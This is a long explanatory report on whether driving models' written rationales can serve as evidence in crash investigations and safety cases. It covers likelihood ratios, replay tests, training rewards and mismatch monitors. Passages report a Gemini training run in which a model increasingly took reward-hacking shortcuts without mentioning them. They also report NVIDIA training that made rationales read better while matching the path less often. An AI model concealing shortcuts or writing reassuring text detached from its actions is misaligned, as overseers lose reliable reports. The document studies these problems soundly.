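Other records would already show the pedestrian, the plan and what the car did. A rationale can add most about causes, but researchers have tested rationales least on that subject.

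### Three explanations and their odds

Investigators of the invented crash would have to consider at least three explanations. The model may have detected the pedestrian too late. It may have detected the pedestrian but not planned to slow down. Or it may have planned to slow down, but the brakes, or the connection to them, may not have worked until 0.8 seconds before impact.

Forensic scientists have a standard way of weighing evidence between rival explanations. British government guidance, *Forensic science activities interpretation and communication*, calls for evaluating findings against at least one pair of mutually exclusive propositions, and typically for reporting the result as a likelihood ratio. This is how much more probable the evidence is if one proposition is true than if the other is. It updates the odds by multiplication:

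odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The DNA guidelines *Assessing the value of forensic biological evidence* say that a scientist gets the ratio by asking what to expect if each proposition is true, and what data can help answer that.

What a rationale can establish about a crash depends on how closely the model's text matches what it registered and planned. Suppose the rationale says the car is slowing for a pedestrian. If the model's text nearly always matches both, a model that had registered the pedestrian but planned to keep its speed would usually have written something else, perhaps that the pedestrian was waiting. In a weakly coupled model, the text describes the images fairly well but is the same whether or not the model plans to slow down.

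The table works through both cases. All the numbers are invented, including the starting probabilities, which represent what investigators believed after seeing the braking record but before reading the text. Braking failure starts with a low probability because the brakes worked at 0.8 seconds.

| Explanation | Before the text | Chance of this text, reliable model | After the text, reliable model | Chance of this text, weakly coupled model | After the text, weakly coupled model |
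|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not perceived | 50% | 1% | 7% | 10% | 11% |
| Perceived but not acted on | 45% | 5% | 31% | 80% | 80% |
| Braking failure | 5% | 90% | 62% | 80% | 9% |

With the reliable model, the recorded sentence is 18 times more probable if the brakes failed than if the model ignored the pedestrian (90% against 5%). The odds between those two explanations go from 9 to 1 against brake failure to 2 to 1 in favour, so investigators should take the brakes apart. With the weakly coupled model, the sentence is equally probable either way, so those odds don't change. Instead, the sentence shifts suspicion from perception to planning. Someone who read the log without knowing how the model behaves could investigate the wrong part of the car.

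Now suppose investigators also recover the brake requests and find none until 0.8 seconds before impact. That practically rules out braking failure, whatever the text was. The probability of "perceived but not acted on" rises to 82% for the reliable model and 88% for the weakly coupled one. Without the text it would have been 47%, so the text helps distinguish a failure to perceive from a failure to act.

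A text about slowing down with no request to slow down is also evidence about the model itself. On the table's numbers, a weakly coupled model is about 15 times more likely to produce this combination than a reliable one. Investigators who initially thought the two kinds of model equally likely should now be about 94% sure that this one is weakly coupled, even if the developer's tests had suggested otherwise.

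Real inputs for such a table are scarce. The closest come from Nguyen and colleagues' simulated scenes, each with a single pedestrian. When the pedestrian was crossing more than 20 metres ahead, 92.0% of Alpamayo 1.5's texts mentioned the person, and 3.9% mentioned something that wasn't there. When the pedestrian was in the car's lane instead, the figures were 75.9% and 19.4%. The second figure in each pair only roughly approximates what investigators need, because it counts any invented object, not just invented pedestrians. For ORION, the figures for a crossing pedestrian were 26.0% and 35.6%, so a mention of a pedestrian in an ORION log might be very weak evidence that one was there.

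If all 22 later texts mention the pedestrian, multiplying by the likelihood ratio 22 more times would seriously overstate the evidence, because the same model wrote them from almost the same images. Whatever caused an error in one text, such as a shadow shaped like a person, would probably cause the same error a tenth of a second later.

According to NIST's *Communicating forensic findings*, a forensic expert should assess how strongly the findings support a proposition, but should not give an opinion on which proposition is true. A laboratory that tested the driving model would therefore report the ratio of 18 and leave the starting odds to someone else. The NTSB would need both the ratio and the starting odds because it has to determine a probable cause.

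### Why silence means less than a mention

Suppose instead that the rationale had been "Keep speed since the lane ahead is clear", or had mentioned only a parked van. The omission would be much weaker evidence that the model had missed the pedestrian than a mention would have been that it had detected them.

Let *a* be the chance that the model mentions a pedestrian it has registered, and *b* the chance that it mentions one it hasn't registered. Then

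likelihood ratio of a mention, in favour of "registered" = *a* / *b*

likelihood ratio of silence, in favour of "missed" = (1 − *b*) / (1 − *a*)

If the model rarely mentions a pedestrian it has not registered, *b* is small and the first ratio can be very large. The second ratio cannot exceed 1 / (1 − *a*), however small *b* is. With *a* at 75% and *b* at 5%, a mention favours "registered" by 15 to 1, while no mention favours "missed" by only 3.8 to 1.

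Failure to mention a pedestrian is weaker evidence on a busy street. A short text has room for only one or two causes, so the model might mention a pedestrian it had registered only 30% of the time. A mention would still favour "registered" by 6 to 1, but an omission would favour "missed" by less than 1.4 to 1. Investigators who began with a 50% probability of a miss would move only to 58% after an omission. A text that describes the lane as clear is stronger evidence of a miss than one that only mentions a van, but the model could still have detected the pedestrian and predicted that they would stay out of the way.

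Driving models' stated reasons sometimes leave out things the models have detected. Nguyen and colleagues placed a stopped car in the lane next to the model's. When the car was more than 20 metres away, 99.3% of Alpamayo 1.5's texts mentioned it, but between 10 and 20 metres only 71.7% did. The model is unlikely to have stopped detecting the car as it got closer, and Nguyen and colleagues think the texts left it out because it was no longer relevant.

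In Motional's tests with a cyclist, the car displayed the concepts behind its planner's decisions as percentages, and "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout. This was misleading about the car as a whole, because the perception system had detected the cyclist. But it correctly indicated that the planner was giving the cyclist almost no weight, and the safety driver responded sensibly by starting the tests at lower speeds. That inference works because Motional's planner can act only on the concepts it displays. A model that writes free text can act on things it doesn't mention, so an omission from its rationale wouldn't support the same conclusion.

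### Testing the stated reason by replay

Replay can answer some of the questions the text leaves open. Investigators would first rerun the model on the unaltered inputs and check that it produces the logged text and trajectory. They would then test the editing tool by using it to put the model's own text back in, as Nguyen and colleagues did. If the trajectory changes, the tool is disturbing the model and any later result is suspect.

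Next, they would erase the pedestrian from every frame of every camera view, as Manalu and colleagues did with the objects in their tests. If the new text no longer mentions a pedestrian but the planned path stays the same, the model had detected the person, but the detection didn't affect its path. If the new plan is faster than the logged one, the model had slowed for the pedestrian, but not enough. If the text still mentions a pedestrian, the original mention didn't depend on this person being there.

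Erasing a person means inventing what was behind them, and the invented patch might itself affect the model. Theodoridis and colleagues avoided this by adding the pedestrian to real footage of a road without one. Crash investigators won't usually have such footage, but they could go back to the street and film it from the same position.

Motional ran a similar test with a real car, which kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The safety driver assumed that the cone was the cause, but the planner's display showed "Approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle ahead. Kenny and colleagues report that when the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place with almost the same readings. So the cone wasn't the cause, and the displayed reason was probably why the planner stopped the car, even though it was false about the road. The test didn't explain why the planner registered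 a stopped vehicle.

Editing the text tests whether the words affected the plan. Investigators could replace "Slow down for the pedestrian crossing ahead" with a paraphrase, with an instruction to keep going, and with an instruction to stop at once. If only the instruction to stop makes the car brake in time, the original text may have been too mild. If none of them does, the fault probably lies in the part of the model that turns text and images into a path.

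Theodoridis and colleagues tried a version of this by swapping the texts between scenes with and without the pedestrian. Showing the pedestrian prevented more collisions than mentioning one in the text. When the pedestrian was in view, the text written for that scene also led to better results than the text from the empty road. Even when they explicitly told the models to stop immediately, most of the plans still ended in a collision.

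Investigators would need to run these tests on the crash itself, because the same model can behave differently in different scenes. Inserted text reliably changed Alpamayo 1.5's plans in Nguyen and colleagues' tests on an empty road, but *CausalDriveBench* reports a single scene in which texts calling for contradictory manoeuvres left the model's path unchanged, whichever of its other inputs the researchers hid.

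Replay can also test causes that the stated rationale leaves out. Song and colleagues found that a car's recent motion can largely determine the plan, and the invented car had been driving at a steady 40 km/h. Investigators could alter the motion record so that the car appears to be slowing already. If the model then brakes for the pedestrian, the steady speed was part of the reason it didn't brake before. Theodoridis and colleagues made a similar change, but only for models that take a single frame. Alpamayo uses several frames, which would still show the street approaching at the original speed and so contradict the altered motion record.

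### What chance and missing data do to a replay

Without the saved random seeds, investigators can only estimate how often the model slows down, and twenty runs are too few. If the car slows in 14 of 20 runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. If it slows in 700 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 67% to 73%.

Even an exact rate wouldn't establish which explanation is right for this crash. Suppose the unaltered replay slows for the pedestrian 95% of the time. Then the crash probably came from an unlucky draw of random numbers, and the text, the images and the weights could all be the same as in a run where the car stopped. That would be an important finding about the design, because a car shouldn't have a one-in-twenty chance of not slowing for a pedestrian. But the car kept making new plans for 2.2 seconds, so bad luck alone is hard to believe unless the plans shared their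 random numbers or each plan was based on the one before.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) tests a diagnosis of a software agent's failure by resetting everything to just before the suspected step, substituting a different action, and letting the agent continue. It repeats this several times and scores the diagnosis by the share of runs that succeed. A crash diagnosis could be scored the same way, for example by how often the car stops once the suspected fault is corrected.

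A street can't be reset the way a software task can. The recorded images come from a car that didn't slow down, so once a replayed plan brakes, the car should be somewhere else and the remaining frames no longer fit. Recorded inputs are therefore good for testing one plan at a time, and anything longer needs a simulator or generated video. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) covers predicting, from a complete driving log, what the front camera would have recorded if the car had braked earlier, and it lists incident analysis and liability as uses. The result is a second model's prediction, with errors of its own. For the invented crash, the stopping distances already show, without any video, that braking at three seconds would have been early enough.

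If the log lacks a camera view or the exact model version, investigators could still try a replay with substitutes. The result would be a reason to look further, but it couldn't confirm why this car acted as it did.

### Is it like a driver's account?

After an ordinary crash, police ask the driver what happened. Drivers forget and have reasons to lie, and even honest people are poor at identifying the causes of their own behaviour. In a study the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. When asked why, none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

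In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the switch, and some praised features that only the rejected face had. A driving model's rationale can likewise give a plausible reason that had no effect on the model's decision.

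A driver's statement to the police also comes after the driver knows the outcome, whereas a logged rationale comes before the crash. A closer human equivalent is a driver who talks while driving. In *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022) analysed three hours of commentary they had recorded from a driving instructor as he drove in London, covering 87 stops and 60 lane changes. The instructor usually said what he had seen, then what he planned to do. When there was a lot to see, he mentioned only what was most relevant, so his silence about a pedestrian would also have been weak evidence that he had missed one. Sometimes he stated a plan only while carrying it out or afterwards.

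A human driver's account is more useful than a model's in one respect, because investigators can ask her follow-up questions, such as which pedestrian she meant, and check her answers against each other. They could also question a driving model, but its answers would be new text, not memories of the crash.

If investigators have the driving model and its inputs, they can replay the last three seconds before impact, remove the pedestrian and see whether the model still brakes. They can't do this with a human driver, so in such cases a rationale could eventually become better evidence of causes than a driver's statement. Without the model and inputs, investigators can't test the rationale this way. It would then need a check like the one in Katy, where a pedal sensor revealed what the driver's account had left out.

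### Is it like a cockpit voice recorder?

Airliners carry a flight data recorder, which stores measurements such as speed and control positions, and a cockpit voice recorder, which stores the crew's conversation, radio calls and other cockpit sounds. A rationale log beside an EDR looks like the same arrangement. Accident investigators use pilots' words to work out what the crew knew and were trying to do.

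A cockpit voice recorder captures much more than stated reasons. It picks up hesitation and disagreement, as well as alarms, switches and engine noise, which don't depend on anyone's understanding of the situation. A rationale log contains only sentences the model was trained to write, and these sound equally confident whether or not the car is about to hit someone.

Pilots also talk to get things done. If one calls for a go-around, the other is supposed to abandon the landing, and investigators can hear the reply and see the result in the flight data. This is the closest parallel to the invented crash, in which one part of the model wrote that the car should slow down and another part, which had access to that text, kept planning at 40 km/h. Theodoridis and colleagues call this kind of failure a "miscommunication" between the language model and the part that plans the path.

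In an aircraft, investigators would treat such a call as good evidence that the pilot who made it had recognised the danger. The call wouldn't explain why the other pilot didn't respond, so they would also look at that pilot's workload and training, and at whether the call was audible. For the car, they would have to look inside the path planner, which produces no text.

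## Can training or monitoring make rationales more reliable?

In the invented crash, the model wrote that it would slow down but kept planning a path at 40 km/h. Training can make such contradictions rarer, and a monitor can catch many of the rest. In one NVIDIA experiment, training raised the share of texts that matched the path from 62% to 85%. In another study, the best monitor caught 21 of 26 mismatches. Neither result shows that the text gives the real reason for the path. A path planner that got its information about the road only from the text would come closer to guaranteeing that, but it would probably drive worse.

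### Rewarding text that matches the path

Alpamayo-R1's last training stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces several texts and paths for the same scene, a program scores each pair, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Alpamayo-R1* describes three rewards. The agreement reward is 1 if the manoeuvre in the text matches the path, and 0 if it doesn't or if the program can't recognise a manoeuvre in the text. For the text-quality reward, a large language model grades the text from 0 to 5 against the reference label for the scene. The third reward covers the path, including its distance from the recorded drive and whether it leads to a collision.

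NVIDIA compared combinations of these rewards on a small version of the model, with half a billion parameters.

| Training | Text grade (0 to 5) | Text matches path | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.1 | 62% | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Text quality rewarded | 4.5 | 53% | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Text quality and agreement rewarded | 4.5 | 85% | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
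| Text quality, agreement and safety rewarded | 4.4 | 83% | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

As the second row shows, when NVIDIA rewarded only the quality of the text, the grade rose by almost half, but the text matched the path less often than before. The grader saw the camera images, the reference label and the new text, but not the path, so the model could earn a better grade without following what it wrote. An investigator would probably have found the new text more convincing, although it was worse evidence of what the car was about to do.

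Adding the agreement reward more than reversed the loss. However, a model can earn that reward either by changing its path to follow the text or by changing its text to describe the path it was going to take anyway. The text is a cause of the manoeuvre only in the first case. Alpamayo-1.5's stronger response to its text is some evidence for that case, though reinforcement learning may not be the only reason the response is stronger.

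Reinforcement learning adjusts the trajectory tokens that the language model writes during training, but on the road the action expert generates the path the car follows. Any improvement in agreement between the rationale and the trajectory tokens therefore has to carry over to the action expert's path.

### A critic that checks every link

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, by Matthew Foutter, Matteo Cercola and colleagues at Stanford, NVIDIA and elsewhere, starts with a human evaluation of this kind of training. An annotator looked at 200 scenes, each with one text generated by an Alpamayo model before reinforcement learning and one generated after. The annotator judged whether the two texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's path was closer to the recorded one.

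Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the newer model's text was better than the older model's. But the newer model often planned a better path even when its text was no better, and sometimes when its text was worse. So the driving can improve without the rationale improving. The evaluation can't show that the model ignores its text, and some categories contain few of the 200 scenes.

Foutter and colleagues then trained a critic, Pinocchio, to look for breaks in a longer rationale. Their planner writes a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre chosen from a fixed list, and then plans a path. Pinocchio asks whether:

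- the description fits the images
- the justification follows from the description
- the manoeuvre follows from the justification
- the path carries out the manoeuvre
- the path also fits the justification.

The fifth and last check catches a path that technically carries out the manoeuvre but makes no sense given the reason. If the reason is a cyclist just ahead and the manoeuvre is "yield", a path on which the vehicle slows slightly and passes within centimetres of the cyclist might satisfy the fourth check but should fail the fifth.

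The researchers trained Pinocchio on labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, using examples that included rationales they had deliberately broken. On 100 test rationales, Gemini's labels matched the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link. Pinocchio matched Gemini's labels 87% of the time overall, and least often on the links that involve the scene description.

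The researchers trained a planner on about 100,000 American driving scenes, rewarding it for its Pinocchio scores, path accuracy and correct formatting, and tested it on about 20,000 German scenes. All five links held in 61.4% of its outputs, compared with 43.4% for a planner rewarded for path accuracy. The figure was 57.5% for a planner whose text was also graded against an expert's, a method similar to NVIDIA's. These differences appear in the paper's abstract as gains of 18% and 4%, but they are percentage points. On American scenes, the lead over the planner with graded text was only 2.4 points.

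The average path error was slightly higher, at 4.32 metres compared with 4.17 metres for the planner rewarded only for accuracy. However, more than a third of the outputs still had at least one broken link. Pinocchio's planner was also worse than its closest rival at describing the scene correctly (69.2% against 76.9%), but better at planning a path that fitted the justification (71.1% against 64.8%). That trade-off may be reasonable for crash investigation, since investigators can use the camera images to spot a wrong description.

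A bigger problem is that Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and scored the final test. The planner was trained to score well with a critic that imitates Gemini, so some of the gain may come from Gemini's scoring biases. Human scoring of the trained planner's outputs would help settle this.

Foutter and colleagues also tested rare scenes. They had Gemini add hazards, such as a fire on the road, an oncoming vehicle in the wrong lane or a falling cyclist, to 66 images and then judge whether the text and path responded appropriately. The planner trained with Pinocchio did both, with the text correctly explaining the response, in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. This is the 1.6-fold improvement in the abstract, but with so few scenes it amounts to about five successes against three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

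In the same test, the planner's path responded to the hazard in 31.8% of cases, or about 21 scenes. In about 16 of those, an investigator reading the log would find the right manoeuvre with a missing or wrong reason. The artificial images may have made the task unusually hard, and Foutter and colleagues treat the scores only as a rough indication.

### Why a consistent rationale can still be unfaithful

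Foutter and colleagues define the ideal as a chain:

scene → description → justification → manoeuvre → path

In a model that works this way, each stage depends only on the one before it. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car has to turn right, because nothing else in the model can keep it in its lane. The paper proves that such a model will always pass the five checks, provided that the judge makes no mistakes. Consistency is therefore necessary for this kind of faithfulness.

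Passing every check isn't sufficient to show that a rationale is true, because the model can still compute its path from the images rather than from its stated reason. Suppose a model writes that there is a red light ahead, that it must stop for the light, and that it will stop, and its path then stops at the line. If the model braked because the car in front was braking, the stated reason is false even though it passes every check.

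So a failed check should count for more than a passed one, but it still doesn't establish a bypass. The proof assumes that each stage follows the meaning of the previous stage's output. A path planner that saw only the words "turn right", but had learned to respond by turning left, would fail the check even though the text had caused the turn.

### Catching a mismatch as the car drives

After training, a monitor can compare each text with its path. Yu and colleagues built several monitors and tested them on the 100 Alpamayo 1.5 texts that human annotators had found reliable. For 26 of these texts, the path didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre.

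Their simplest monitor is a reconstruction of the program behind NVIDIA's agreement reward. It uses a list of 200 phrases to recognise manoeuvres. The others pass the text and a summary of the path to an AI judge, which scores how well they match from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. In the best version, the judge also gets the path's distance from the centre of the lane, taken from a detailed map.

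| Monitor | Mismatches caught, of 26 | False alarms, of 74 | Typical time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed reward program | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5, path only | 18 | 15 | not measured |
| Claude Opus 5.5, path and lane | 21 | 4 | not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, path and lane | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B, path and lane | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14, path and lane | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

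The lane data matters because roads bend, which also made the left-or-right comparisons in the intervention studies unreliable. In one scene, the text described nudging left around a trash bin, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading because the lane curved right. Relative to the lane's centre, the car had moved from 0.96 metres on the right to 0.54 metres on the left, which matched the text. Opus 5.5 flagged a mismatch without the lane data, but not with it.

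The reconstructed program scored poorly, and if NVIDIA's original makes similar errors, training with the agreement reward has penalized some good matches and rewarded some bad ones. Yu and colleagues caution that their version may differ from the original. The program may also have scored poorly because training had already removed the mismatches it can detect, leaving mostly those it can't.

Alpamayo plans about ten times a second. The reconstructed program can easily keep up, but of the AI judges that Yu and colleagues timed, only Jev, which returns probabilities instead of writing an answer, came close to that speed. Jev also raised the most false alarms. Requiring two alarms in a row reduces false alarms. With Qwen as the judge, this requirement raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

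All these figures come from texts that people had already checked and found reliable. A monitor in a car would also receive the unreliable third, which accompanied 8 of the 17 unsafe paths in the full set of 150. If a text wrongly describes the lane as clear and the path continues at full speed, the two are consistent and the monitor raises no alarm.

### What a logged mismatch would tell an investigator

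From the best monitor's results, an alarm is about 15 times more probable when the text and path really differ than when they match (21 of 26 against 4 of 74). Yu and colleagues chose their scenes for variety, and just over a quarter had a mismatch. If only 5% of plans in ordinary driving did, the same monitor's alarms would be wrong more often than right:

(0.05 × 0.81) / (0.05 × 0.81 + 0.95 × 0.054) ≈ 44% correct

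At ten plans a second, a false-alarm rate of 5.4% would also produce about 1,900 false alarms an hour. Investigators should therefore be careful about blaming the planner because of a single alarm in a crash log. A steady run of alarms in the last three seconds before the crash would be more informative, though consecutive alarms aren't independent.

A correct alarm would show that the model planned something other than what it wrote. In the invented crash, investigators would then suspect the path planner rather than the brakes. If there was no alarm because the path did call for slowing, they would check the brakes first. But an alarm can't show whether the text or the path was the right response to the road, or why they differed.

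Investigators who have the text, the path and the map don't need the car's monitor to find a mismatch. They can run the slowest and most accurate judge afterwards, or compare the records themselves. The monitor is more useful for deciding what data to keep. Yu and colleagues suggest a sensitive setting, with an alarm at any score up to 4, if the only response is to log the plan for review. At that setting the monitors caught at least 88.5% of mismatches, but more than half of the alarms were false. An alarm could trigger the recorder to save the images and model inputs from a near miss, which an event data recorder would not capture because nothing hit the car.

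Mismatches between the text and the path were also somewhat linked to danger. The best monitor flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths and 18 of the 91 safe ones. The other two unsafe paths did exactly what the text described, so a log with no mismatches wouldn't show that the driving model was safe.

### Forcing the decision through the text

A monitor can also change what the car does. Yu and colleagues describe work by Yilin Wu and others on tabletop robots, in which the robot generates several possible movements, a simulator predicts the outcome of each, and a vision-language model picks the one that best fits the robot's written plan. In a car, the written plan would influence the path, because a different plan could lead to a different choice. But the model could only choose among the generated paths, so a plan to stop wouldn't help if every path went through the pedestrian.

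The stricter option is to remove the planner's direct access to the scene. The chain that Foutter and colleagues define does this, but the planner they trained still receives the images, so the small loss of accuracy they measured doesn't include the effect of removing them. That loss could be much larger. The last stage of their chain receives only a manoeuvre, such as "keep lane", which is the same on a straight road and on a bend. Even on a gentle bend, a car that carried straight on would leave its lane before the end of a 6.4-second plan.

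A practical version could give the path planner the lane geometry, the route and the car's speed, and leave the text as its only source of information about other road users. A pedestrian could then affect the path only through the text. The text would have to be much more detailed than Alpamayo's, with distances and speeds for each relevant road user, and generating it would slow every pass.

Omissions would also become more dangerous if the path planner had only the text. Nguyen and colleagues found that Alpamayo-1.5's texts sometimes leave out a pedestrian in the car's own lane. At present, the model can still brake for that person, but a planner with only the text would have no basis for braking until a later text mentioned the pedestrian. A separate emergency-braking system could cover such cases, but its interventions would need their own log because the rationale wouldn't explain them.

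Ordinary driving scores could easily hide this drawback. Song and colleagues' planner, for example, scored just as well without images. A fair test would have to focus on scenes where another road user forces a change.

Closing the bypass would guarantee that the text affected the path, but the planner might still respond to the words in ways that don't match their ordinary meaning. If developers train both stages together, "slowing for the pedestrian" and "slow down for the pedestrian" could produce different amounts of braking. As with ORION, text can affect a car's path even when its meaning has no effect. Motional's fixed concepts leave less room for such a private code than free text does, and researchers can test for one by paraphrasing the text and checking whether the path stays the same.

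### When training rewards text for looking right

Every method that scores the text of a rationale risks teaching the model to write what scores well. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google involving a general language model rather than a driving model. Such models sometimes "hack" a training task by taking a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the work. In this case, a penalty for shortcuts also acted on the model's written reasoning by mistake.

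Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

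If the signs of hacking track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common:

(1.26 × 36.4) / 11.2 ≈ 4.1

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

This doesn't show that driving models hide their reasons. NVIDIA's small model had a milder problem, in which the grade for its text rose while the text's agreement with the path fell. Neither case requires an intention to deceive, since training favours whatever scores well.

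There are also reasons to think that written reasoning in general models is often informative. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their team at Google DeepMind helped move researchers away from the belief that such reasoning is often unfaithful. A model working on a long problem may need to write down its intermediate steps to solve it at all, which ties the text to the answer. Driving models depend less on their text. Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's text hardly changed its path, so training could alter the text considerably without making the driving worse.

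### If developers know that regulators will read the text

A developer could make a model's rationales misleading without intending to. Suppose a regulator questions the rationale "Keep speed since the pedestrian will probably wait". Engineers might add that sentence to a list of bad outputs, grade it lower in the next round of training, or choose the model version that writes fewer sentences like it. Any of these could change the wording without changing how fast the car passes pedestrians.

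Training could make a rationale weaker evidence by lowering its likelihood ratio. In the invented crash, the reliable model's sentence about slowing down favoured brake failure over an ignored pedestrian by 18 to 1 (90% against 5%). If training taught the model to write a similar sentence whenever a pedestrian was in view, the 5% might rise to 60%. The ratio would then fall to 1.5 to 1, and the sentence would barely help investigators tell the two explanations apart. Statements that the car was keeping its speed could still be informative, but investigators would see fewer of them.

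One response is to neither reward nor penalise the text of rationales. Google now cites its accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A car developer could likewise reward only the driving, and a regulator could penalise unsafe manoeuvres and missing logs but not anything disclosed in a rationale. NVIDIA would have to change its published recipe, which grades the text directly. The rationales might then be clumsier and contain more mistakes about the scene, which investigators could correct using the camera images.

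A better approach is to score the model on interventions. An examiner changes the rationale's text or removes the pedestrian from the scene, then measures how the path changes. A more reassuring rationale can't improve that score. Even if the developer trains the model to pass this test, the easiest way to pass may be to make the path respond to the stated reason, which is what investigators want.

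Foutter and colleagues tested one planner trained with a reward based on swapped rationales. All five links held in 43.9% of its outputs, almost the same as the 43.4% for the planner rewarded only for accuracy. This score measures consistency, so the reward may still have made the planner follow its text more closely without making the text more consistent. A fairer test would change the text of both trained planners and compare their paths.

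A model could also learn to respond only to the kinds of edits it had seen in training. An outside body would therefore have to keep some of its test scenes and edits secret, and repeat the tests for each new version of the model. In general AI models, several of the properties that make monitoring possible are already weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

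Carmakers could copy a proposal from developers of general models. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) call readable reasoning a fragile opportunity and urge developers to consider how their decisions affect it. According to TNW (2026), they also call for standard tests, with the results and their limitations published alongside each model. For a driving model, the developer should also disclose every reward, filter or selection step that acted on the model's rationales, so that an investigator can judge whether the model had learned to write a reassuring sentence regardless of its plan.

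## Could a rationale support a safety case under UL 4600 or ISO/PAS 8800?

UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 give developers a lot of freedom in choosing evidence, so a developer could include rationales in a safety case under either, but would have to justify any claim based on them. Rationales are hard to defend as direct evidence of safety, because the tests needed to make them believable would support the same claim without them. They are easier to defend as a way to find hazards and detect changes in a fleet's behavior.

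### How a safety case works

A safety case connects claims to evidence through arguments. As *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes, the developer starts with a broad claim and splits it into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them. A small example for yielding to pedestrians might read:

- Claim: The robotaxi yields to pedestrians at the city's marked crossings in daylight.
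- Argument: The test encounters were a fair sample of those crossings, so the car will behave there as it did in the tests.
- Evidence: The car yielded in all 3,000 test encounters.

The case depends on an argument that past test results support a claim about future driving. Suppose a critic points out that none of the 3,000 pedestrians was a child. The results would still be correct, but they wouldn't support the claim for children. An objection like this is called a defeater. The developer could answer it by testing with child-sized dummies. It could also limit the claim to adults, but a robotaxi can't avoid meeting children, so another part of the case would have to cover them.

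Even with a perfectly fair sample, a developer whose system passes *n* independent tests without a failure can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 3,000 tests, that limit is one in 1,000, so a fleet that meets 10,000 pedestrians a day could still fail ten times a day. To show by driving alone that fatal crashes happen less than once per 100 million miles, a developer would need about 300 million miles without one, and might have to start again after a major software update.

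Safety engineers therefore also want evidence about how a system works. If they know a car slows because of the pedestrian, they have some reason to expect it to slow at a crossing they never tested. A rationale looks like this kind of evidence.

### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for autonomous products that operate without human supervision, so it doesn't cover Level 2 systems such as Ford's BlueCruise or Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The third and current edition, from March 2023, added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

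UL 4600 prescribes topics that a safety case must address, but no pass marks. UL's *Intent and key principles* says the standard sets no acceptable level of risk and doesn't require any particular technology. Most of its text is a long list of prompts, graded from mandatory to recommended. Philip Koopman, one of the standard's main authors, describes them in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* as "all the 'Did you think of that?' things to consider". They include lightning striking a moving car and black tyre treads lying on fresh black asphalt. The scope section calls the requirements necessary but possibly not sufficient, and developers are supposed to add their own prompts (UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*).

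Under UL 4600, developers also define what "safe" means, because a product is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable as the safety case defines it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which Koopman co-wrote, notes the latitude this gives developers, but adds that they must then show that their argument meets the goal they set.

UL 4600 also covers machine learning. The version that UL's panel voted on in 2019 required a developer who claimed that the car's perception worked acceptably to report at least how often it missed real objects and how often it detected objects that weren't there. The developer could add "other relevant metrics", according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021).

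An end-to-end model has no separate perception module to test, so a developer might try to get these two rates from its rationales. The miss rate would be too high where short texts leave out pedestrians the model has detected, and too low where a text mentions a pedestrian whom the planned path ignores.

UL 4600 calls for an independent assessment as well as the developer's own. For the 2022 edition, UL revised the assessment requirements and renamed the developer's "self-audit" a "self-assessment" (Underwriters Laboratories, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, 2022). The public summaries don't specify how independent the outside assessor must be. The assessor's independence matters for rationales because the developer chooses the model, the training rewards and usually the test scenes. An assessor who only reads the rationales can check whether they are plausible but can't tell whether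 they reflect how the model made its decisions.

A safety case can also become wrong after the car goes on sale, so UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that test the case's claims while the cars are in service. If the case assumes that the system misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000, an indicator could track the actual rate. A rate of three in 10,000 would show that part of the case is false, even if nobody has been hurt.

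Engineers from the Volkswagen group and their academic co-authors (Ratiu, Rohlinger et al., 2024) think that developers often leave it unclear how safety performance indicators (SPIs) contribute to safety. Their paper, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, proposes a standard way to argue for using SPIs, as well as "meta-SPIs" that check whether the indicators themselves still perform as expected.

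### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

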